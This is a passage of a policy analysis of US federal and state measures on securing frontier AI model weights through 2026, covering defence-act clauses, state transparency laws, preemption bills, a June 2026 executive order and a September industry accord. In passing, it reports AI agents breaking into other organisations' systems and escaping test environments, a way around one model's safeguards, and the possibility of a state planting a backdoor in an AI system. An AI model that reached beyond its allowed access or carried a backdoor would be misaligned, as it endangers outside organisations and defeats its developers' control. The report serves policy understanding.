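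Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026), lawyers who reviewed the act in January, called it "an important first". The existing cybersecurity clause in defence contracts protects sensitive Pentagon information on contractors' computers, so it probably does not cover the weights of a commercial model, which are the developer's own property.

The new clause would bind any company with a Pentagon contract to develop, deploy, store or host AI, so cloud providers would have to comply as well as developers. If the Pentagon buys a model that is also offered to the public, the same weights are also on the developer's commercial servers, and it is open to argument whether the clause would cover those copies. The Pentagon could argue that it does, because the definition in section 1513 covers every component of the purchased system's development and deployment. The developer could reply that Congress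 asked for "narrowly tailored" requirements and aimed the framework at risks to the Defense Department.

The clause would probably not cover a developer's newest model, often the one a thief most wants, until the Pentagon bought it. It might also exclude a developer that supplies the Pentagon only through a cloud company's contract, unless the Pentagon extended the clause to subcontractors.

Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so the clause could be mild for most suppliers. It set no deadline for the framework or the purchasing rule. The only fixed date in section 1513 was 16 June 2026, 180 days after enactment, when the Secretary was due to update the defence committees on progress.

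The neighbouring section 1512 has firmer dates. It gives the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for its own AI systems and until 31 August 2026 to report on threats and protections (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the policy must address counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, ways to bypass a model's safeguards, and unauthorised access.

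As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the policy, the report or the framework. It may have finished some of them, since internal policies and reports to committees often stay private. A new purchasing rule would be harder to miss, because the Pentagon normally announces such changes in the Federal Register and asks for comments. So section 1513 has most likely not bound any AI developers so far, only the Pentagon itself.

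The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a draft of the technology provisions for next year's act, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities at the Pentagon and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

### A playbook from the National Security Agency

Another proposal, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, would direct the National Security Agency (NSA), which knows how foreign spies work, to write an "AI Security Playbook" of strategies to defend AI "from technology theft by threat actors" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, who both sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a Senate version that November, FedScoop reported.

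Under the Senate version, the NSA would also distribute the guidance and report its progress to Congress, according to AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). The playbook could have supplied some of the government help that RAND thought companies would probably need to reach SL5, but developers could have chosen not to follow it.

The House bill had not left the committee that received it on the day it was introduced, according to a mid-2026 entry on a bill-tracking site, wtfvote.us' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). Neither version appears to have passed since, and both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The NSA can give advice without the bill, and had already published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which BIS tried to make compulsory for data centres abroad.

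### What California makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, and the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally means weights the developer has not published, which would include those of a closed model already on sale.

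The Commerce Department asked developers a similar question in January 2024, but their answers were confidential. California requires developers to publish their answers, so outsiders can compare them.

According to the California Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, it "does not prescribe any particular standards", and developers only have to explain whether and how they address each subject. As with the federal reporting duty, a developer can comply by truthfully reporting poor security. If the government instead set a required standard, a company that fell short would be breaking the law even if it reported this honestly.

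SB 53 goes slightly beyond disclosure by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework says that no employee can reach the weights alone, and one engineer copies them without a colleague's approval, the state attorney general has grounds to sue. A framework that says only that the company "restricts access to appropriate staff" commits it to almost nothing, so developers have an incentive to be vague. Developers may also redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. This is sensible, because a full description would help a thief, but it leaves outsiders with less to compare.

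According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A theft of its model weights would cost it far more, and the embarrassment of a lawsuit over its security might too.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the California Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025). If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model and used it quietly, the company would not have to report the theft to California. A spy agency would aim for a quiet theft, so the state is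 unlikely to learn of the cases that matter most to national security.

### New York and Illinois

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed California with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

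CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the state and international frontier AI rules it compared call for developers to protect their weights. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but this does little to protect weights because the states' definitions of an incident require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

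The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027. Starting in 2028, large developers must undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The audits' effect on security will depend on what the auditors measure. Auditors who check a company only against its own framework could certify that it follows a weak plan. Even such an audit might find neglected accounts and forgotten copies of the weights.

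### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. If it did so for frontier AI without writing its own rule on model weights, the clearest binding duty to secure them would disappear. Trump has supported preemption, and its supporters in Congress have repeatedly tried to enact it.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from the administration's tax and spending bill. Supporters then tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the defence act, but negotiators left it out after resistance from both parties, MeriTalk reported. The act did include the Pentagon's new duty on AI theft.

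An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, but it can direct the Justice Department to challenge one in court. After Trump's December 2025 order on a national AI policy, the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Colorado law at issue concerns discrimination by algorithms and has little to do with model weights.

A bipartisan compromise posed a more serious threat to the state laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan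 wrote that she came to support the bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office presented the draft as a way to "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the draft's wording could displace all three. The Institute for Law & AI argued in July that the draft would do more harm than good because it preempts state laws.

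The draft would have had the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the security measures that protect model weights, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The states have no equivalent. The audit could have given Congress an independent account of how well the leading companies guard their models before it decided whether to set a standard.

Congress kept considering preemption through the autumn. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by then.

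Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three main frontier AI bills in Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* and found that none would override stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). As of 4 December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the three state laws.

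### Would the pending bills set a standard for weights?

Four proposals under consideration in late 2026 would all give the federal government more power over frontier models than it had under Biden's orders, but they focus on whether a model is safe to release.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Democratic bill; Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined | The government could block dangerous models |
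| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Announced on 3 December | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Models would have to meet government safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated in Congress; Politico published it in October | The government could block a model after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court |

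The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced, came closest to a standard for weights. Much like California's law, it would have required large developers to publish, and comply with, a framework that covers "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights". But it would also have given a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks, including requirements for weight security.

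An official might have used that power to require every developer to reach SL3, or only to require that the section on weights be detailed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) called the rulemaking authority "narrow", which favours the second reading.

The July bill was stronger than the state laws in other ways. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would have counted as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The bill's definition of a large developer required at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, but set the revenue threshold at only $50 million. It could have covered a well-funded laboratory that sells little but has weights worth stealing.

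Licensed outside organisations would also have assessed companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have judged whether each company's frameworks and practices kept catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill defined acceptable risk as risk outweighed by the model's expected benefits. Because its definition of catastrophic risk included dangers from how a developer stores a model, an assessor could have marked down a company for leaving a dangerous model easy to steal. Assessors would have judged each company individually, without a fixed list of measures.

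Hashim, Irwin and Ford say Trahan's later revision has no binding federal safety standards. Their comparison does not mention weight security in any of the three bills. As specialists in AI policy, they would probably have noticed an explicit standard, so the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts most likely leave the matter to a regulator.

A regulator could use either bill to improve weight security. Under the MONITOR Act, it might refuse to approve a release until the developer secured the weights. But a thief can copy a model as soon as training produces it, so a condition on release may come too late. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Officials with this access could notice poor security early, although "safety standards" for a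 model need not cover the servers that hold it.

Anthropic's draft looks least likely to help. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that passage (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The public dispute has centred on releases and state powers, and nothing in it suggests that the draft sets a standard for securing weights.

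Congress had little time left to pass any of these proposals before its session ended on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed immediately, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months later, in mid-2028.

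## The June 2026 order and the September 2026 accord

While Congress debated its bills, the White House set up its own process for reviewing dangerous models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let officials examine a model with advanced hacking abilities before other outside users get it. The order states a policy against theft by foreign adversaries but lets developers decide how well to guard their weights. In September six companies signed a White House accord, promising to check their own models and have outsiders check them too.

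### Why the White House acted

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications on its own. The company shared the model with 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their software. When Anthropic wanted to add another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve everyone.

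Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the administration seemed to be reconsidering its opposition to safety measures. The Office of the National Cyber Director had met with technology and security companies the week before, and with trade groups separately. One idea under discussion would have required the Pentagon to test the AI models that federal, state and local governments use, so developers could have avoided testing only by not supplying those governments.

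The administration settled on something milder. By late May it had a draft order that Trump was due to sign at a White House ceremony. According to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, he postponed the ceremony because he worried the policy could weaken America's technological lead, then signed a similar order less than two weeks later.

The final order differed little from the draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to a model. Trump cut this to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. He also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. A developer could lose its lead over a competitor during a three-month wait, so the cut probably dealt with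 much of Trump's worry.

In the order's opening section, Trump credits his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers and adds that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations", without presenting the order as a change of mind.

### How the review works

Much of the order is about defending computers that don't belong to AI developers. One section of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's own systems and to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Section 3 covers the developers of frontier models and gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review.

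Three departments lead this work: the Treasury, the Pentagon through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the director of CISA, its cybersecurity agency. They must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. Section 3 does not name CAISI, despite its testing agreements, or BIS, which had written the most detailed federal conditions for storing weights. CAISI could still contribute through NIST. The choice of leaders makes sense for a policy on hacking, because the NSA has experience breaking into networks and CISA has experience defending them.

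The leading departments first develop a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. They use these tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials may share the results with developers where appropriate. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to prepare models for them, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests are any good.

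The director of the NSA then decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials, a shorter list that leaves out Commerce. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

A benchmark is a better guide to danger than the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order, since it can identify a small model that hacks well and exclude a large one that does not. However, it can be used only once there is a model to test.

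Everything that involves the developer is voluntary. Under the framework that section 3 tells officials to design, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

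For example, if a developer planned to release a covered model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 May, it could give officials access from 1 April. The public might get the model in June or not at all. An Associated Press story in Newsday described the review as lasting up to a month before public release, but the text counts the days back from the release to partners. It does not specify what should happen if a developer releases a model to everyone at once, without first releasing it to partners.

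The arrangement for partners resembles what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, except that the government would help pick the organisations. The text does not specify who decides if the developer and the officials disagree, as they had over Anthropic's 70 additional organisations.

### What the order says about theft

Section 1 makes it US policy "to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Model weights are among AI developers' most valuable intellectual property, so the policy covers them. But this statement of policy assigns no agency a task, and the order never mentions weights by name.

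The only explicit security terms that concern a developer's model are in section 3, which makes the government's access to a covered model subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". On the most natural reading, these terms protect the developer from careless or disloyal officials. They cover what the government does with the model while it has access, for up to 30 days before the partners get it. They do not require the developer to protect its own copies.

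How much the terms matter depends on what "access" means. If officials send questions to a model on the developer's servers, the weights never leave the company, and the terms mainly protect the test results and any trade secrets the testers see. If the developer hands over a copy to run on a classified network, the government holds weights that foreign spies would want to steal, and the rules on insiders become essential. The order allows either arrangement. It also attaches no security terms to trusted partners' access, although the framework may do so.

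The order could have made designation trigger a security requirement. When the NSA director designates a covered frontier model, the government has identified a model that would be unusually dangerous if stolen. Because developers can ask about models still in development, officials might know this months before release. They could then expect the company to meet RAND's SL3 or SL4, or at least ask how it stores the weights, but section 3 requires neither. A developer could have its model designated, cooperate fully with the tests, and leave the weights no better guarded than before. NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days later, did offer willing companies help with security.

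Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This could cover a hacker who used one model to steal another's weights. An employee who copied the weights onto a hard drive would be breaking other laws, but the priority would apply only if AI played a part in the theft. Foreign intelligence officers rarely stand trial in the United States in any case.

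### Security standards and export control

Trump specified in section 3(c) that nothing in section 3 lets officials make developers obtain a licence or other government permission before they build a new AI model or make it available to others.

The government could set a security standard requiring every developer of a covered model to keep the weights on isolated servers, without making developers seek permission for releases. Section 3(c) does not rule this out, but section 3 does not authorise it, so an agency would need another legal basis, such as the Pentagon's purchasing rules under section 1513 of the 2026 defence act.

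A standard closing provision of the order also preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including BIS's power over exports. Ten days later, the government used export law against American AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

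Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

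In some ways the June 2026 directive went further than Biden's abandoned licence requirement for model weights, 4E091. In 2025 BIS had not restricted access through apps and APIs, and had exempted most permanent foreign employees of American developers. The directive restricted both app and API access and these employees' access to two named models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

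The episode matters for weight security mainly as evidence of the government's powers. Officials who can cut off a model's foreign users with a letter probably also have the legal authority to require a licence before its weights leave the country, and to set storage conditions in that licence. They have not publicly done so, and such conditions would not apply to weights that stay in the United States.

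The directive also made the voluntary review look less optional. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives considered it risky to bypass the review, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. OpenAI had delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted that it creates extensive machinery, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review period. Skadden, another law firm, advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

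This pressure helps the government get models for testing but does much less for weight security. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the NSA has to hand over its model, but nobody has publicly asked it to show how it stores the weights.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through it with staff from the leading companies.

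Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those at the meeting and reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Microsoft also took part in the review, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

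Outsiders know about the contents from leaks. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it does not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Ramkumar's sources agreed, adding that the framework calls for tests only of closed American models that show state-of-the-art hacking abilities on benchmarks. This would probably include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. The sources also expected arguments over what "state-of-the-art" means.

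Exempting open-weight models makes no difference to theft, but is harder to defend as a policy on misuse. If testers find a problem after release, a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Officials may have judged that the risk was still small because open models had not caught up with the best closed American ones. That reasoning would weaken as the gap narrowed.

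According to three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only the participating companies would get the details. On 9 September, 28 groups asked Trump to release it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They warned that a text known only to the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and said Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

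The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. Americans for Prosperity is closely linked to the foundation that had called Biden's reporting rule an abuse of the Defense Production Act. Although Biden's rule and Trump's framework had very different opponents, some people who thought the rule went too far also disliked the framework's secrecy.

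CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The text is most likely still private, since a later release would probably have attracted wide coverage.

Because the framework is secret, it is impossible to tell whether it improves weight security. Officials had to turn the order's "appropriate" cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements into specific terms, and they could have added conditions for developers and trusted partners. The leaks mention no such terms or conditions, but the people who talked to reporters were mostly describing which models need testing. Under Biden's proposed reporting rule, the public could read the questions BIS would ask companies, though not their answers, whereas under the August framework it can read neither.

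### The accord of 29 September

The companies made their next commitment in public, in a two-page document that Trump published on Truth Social on 29 September. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, which had seen the framework and had its own testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

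The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

| Layer | Who does the work | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Staff who run the controls | Monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use; prevent models from getting into systems they should not |
| Internal checks | A team inside the company | Confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
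| Outside assessment | An independent auditor or evaluator | Judge whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of the board of directors | Receive reports from all the others and make sure the company acts on them |

Large listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee, so that bad news can reach the board through several channels. OpenAI was an example of why that matters. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

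Weight security does not appear in the detailed accounts of the accord. Mascellino describes all four layers without mentioning model weights or theft. The first layer covers cybersecurity, along with biological and chemical threats, but as a danger that the model poses to others. A company could satisfy it by monitoring its model's hacking abilities closely, even if it protected the model's weights poorly.

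The companies' commitment to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways might indirectly help protect weights. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments and reached other organisations' systems. An AI agent that can get into another organisation's network might also reach its own developer's weight storage, or an outsider might trick it into doing so. Strict limits on what agents can access would close that route. NIST's draft on data-centre security had also identified this risk, counting agents as insiders.

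The voluntary pledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made in 2023 were much more specific about weight theft than the 2026 accord, and the promise on weights arguably still stands alongside the accord. The accord provides for an outside auditor, which the pledges lacked, but as far as the published accounts show, it does not require the auditor to look at weight security.

### Who audits, and what "morally binding" means

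The accord requires the outside auditor or evaluator to be independent. Neither Mascellino nor Duball reports any rules on who may do the audits, who chooses the auditor or whether the results will be public. In financial auditing, the company hires the auditor, but the law specifies who is qualified and what an audit must include. The standards for AI audits are less settled. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices for AI safety, so for now the audited firms will help decide what the auditors measure.

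This would still be an advance if the companies chose demanding auditors. Evaluators with access to internal systems and staff would learn things that government testers, who mostly see only the model itself, do not. The companies could also voluntarily add weight security to the audit. This would cost little extra because the auditors would already be checking who can access which systems.

Trump told reporters that the agreement was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. He argued that the models' complexity makes it hard for outsiders to get into them. Duball reports that the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating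 ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the accord a positive step in many ways.

A company that never appoints an auditor would not be fined, but it would publicly break its word to the president, and customers, investors and journalists might hold that against it. The White House can also show its displeasure informally, which the companies have reason to take seriously after the June directive. But officials would have to notice and care, and a company that guarded its weights badly would not obviously have broken the accord.

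State law may turn some of these promises into legal duties. A company that wrote the accord's audits into the safety framework it publishes under California's law could face a lawsuit for skipping them. The accord adds most to that law on outside checks, where the law is weak, and appears to add nothing on theft.

### What the signatories have done since

Little is publicly known about what the six companies have done to carry out the accord. By early December none appeared to have named an auditor or announced a board committee created for it, and no joint standards were publicly known. Two months is a short time to hire an auditor for a type of audit without settled standards, and some of the companies may think their existing committees and outside evaluators already meet the terms. At the signing, Zuckerberg called the accord a start and said it would not be the only thing the companies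 did.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has not announced any standards for how developers guard their weights either.

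## Did dropping the mandates leave a security gap?

As far as is publicly known, no federal rule as of late 2026 required developers to secure their model weights within the United States, and no one had shown that the voluntary arrangements improved that security. Critics call this a gap. They argue that a foreign state with a stolen frontier model could harm the whole country, but the developer would bear only part of that harm and so spends too little on preventing theft. They add that a developer that slowed down to improve its security would lose ground to rivals, and that the testing the government now relies on evaluates models but does not protect them.

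Few critics argue all four steps. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on weights, set out the economic ones most clearly in the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). Arnold, a political scientist, stressed the harm to the country in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), a response to the AI Action Plan, and compared AI companies to "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs". Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, asked of the plan "where's the dedicated pillar for security and trust?" in CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025). In the same article, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, praised the plan for keeping the government mostly out of the way.

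### What a thief would gain over the free models

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argued that the main danger was the theft of models that companies use internally but have not released, which can be more advanced than anything on sale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that these include models without safeguards and models that staff have tuned to bring out dangerous abilities so they can measure them. The Cipher Brief also expected Chinese companies to use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones, which would help them get around American chip controls.

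Someone who steals the weights of a publicly sold model can get more than its customers do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public but offered Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. Fable 5 runs behind more classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

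Defenders of the shift can reply that stealing a model gains a thief little over downloading a good one for free. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo from the think tank IAPS that argues for stronger protection, put China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by six to seven months in hacking ability. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best open model about three months behind the best closed models on sale, judging by general benchmarks. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the Action Plan, Caleb Withers wrote that Chinese open models were already beating American ones. So China, which American officials accuse of theft more often than any other country, has less need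 to steal models than a country without an AI industry would.

The reply is strong, but a few months can matter a great deal in hacking. In CAISI's browser tests, the strongest models took full control about half the time, and the open model Kimi K3 never did. Developers also use their lead to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and a thief with a copy of the model would cancel that head start. The estimates also compare published models, whereas a thief could take an unreleased one. A spy who stayed inside a developer's network could copy each new model as it appeared and so avoid falling months behind.

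Guarding weights still only delays the risks of frontier models. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, open models will eventually pose the same risks as today's frontier models. BIS had allowed for this in its 2025 export rule, which would have stopped covering closed models once open ones matched them.

### Why a company might spend too little

Nevo acknowledges that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their property, but argues that they bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises it. For example, a foreign state might plant a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime, and the backdoor would not harm the developer in peacetime.

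Suppose, using invented figures, that a defence against theft costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, the defence saves the developer an average of $50 million a year, so a careful finance director would turn it down. If the theft would also cost hospitals, banks and the armed forces $9 billion, the defence saves an average of $500 million a year in total and is well worth buying from the public's point of view.

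A developer may not bear even its own share of the harm from a breach. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in the 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if the public never learns of a hack, the company's customers and the country may suffer while its reputation does not. In early 2023, a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work and took details of how its technology was designed, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI told its employees and board that April but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had no customer data and appeared to have no government ties.

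Companies, their lobbyists and some policymakers say that developers do not need onerous rules because they already want to avoid both a technical catastrophe and Chinese domination. Arnold rejects this argument, but there is evidence for it. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, before it was sure that its models had reached the danger level that called for it, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). By August 2026 the company listed ten controls on its weights, including caps on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, and a list of the only programs allowed to run. US law did not make any of these controls a standard, and BIS had wanted similar data caps for weights abroad.

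The limits of that protection also fit the critics' theory. According to rud.is's summary of the August report, Anthropic designed its standard to stop criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or nation-states with new methods of attack. A company that counted only its own losses might draw the line there, because a commercial rival with the weights could take its customers, while an intelligence service probably would not. But a company that cared about the whole country might draw the same line if nobody could yet stop the most capable states, as RAND judged in 2024. Developers do not publish what they spend on guarding weights, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and Nevo's argument, though sound economics, has little measurement to support it.

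### The penalty for going first

Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main race. If fewer employees can reach the weights, some will find it harder to contribute, and when information is divided up, fewer people look at each research problem. A company could not accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. Brundage thinks most single measures do far less harm, so companies tighten security gradually and do as much as they believe they can without falling too far behind. He thinks this would not be enough against the most sophisticated states.

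AI Lab Watch, a website that follows the companies' safety policies, adds that a developer cannot easily prove how secure it is, so each company will suspect the others of skimping on security and have less reason to pay for its own.

The companies have put some of this in writing. In the policies that AI Lab Watch examined, all three leading developers left themselves room to do less if others did less:

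- OpenAI wrote that it could adjust its safeguards if it confirmed that a rival had released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.
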